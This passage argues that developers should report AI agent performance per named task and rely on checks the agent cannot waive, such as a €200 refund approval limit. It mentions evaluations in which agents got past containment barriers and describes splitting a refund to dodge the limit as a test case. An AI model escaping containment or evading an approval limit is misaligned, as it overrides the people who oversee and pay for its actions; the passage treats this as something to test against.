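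But if developers published nothing general, buyers would have to rely on advertisements and their own experience. Vafa and colleagues found that people who see a model do well at one thing guess poorly about where else it will succeed. Developers can publish results for many named tasks, with the harness, scoring rules and number of runs, without combining them into a verdict. The word "reliable" should apply only to categories in which someone has sampled cases and tested the system against a threshold.

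Some claims about limits on an agent's actions can be general because they do not depend on the mix of tasks. For example, a shop's payment software can block its agent from paying a refund above €200 without a person's approval. If the agent cannot change that limit, it applies even to requests that nobody anticipated, though the agent may still handle those requests badly. Pan and colleagues recommend independent checks like this that the agent cannot waive. They also mention cyber evaluations in which agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, so testers need to try to get around the refund limit too, for example by having the agent split one large refund into several small ones.
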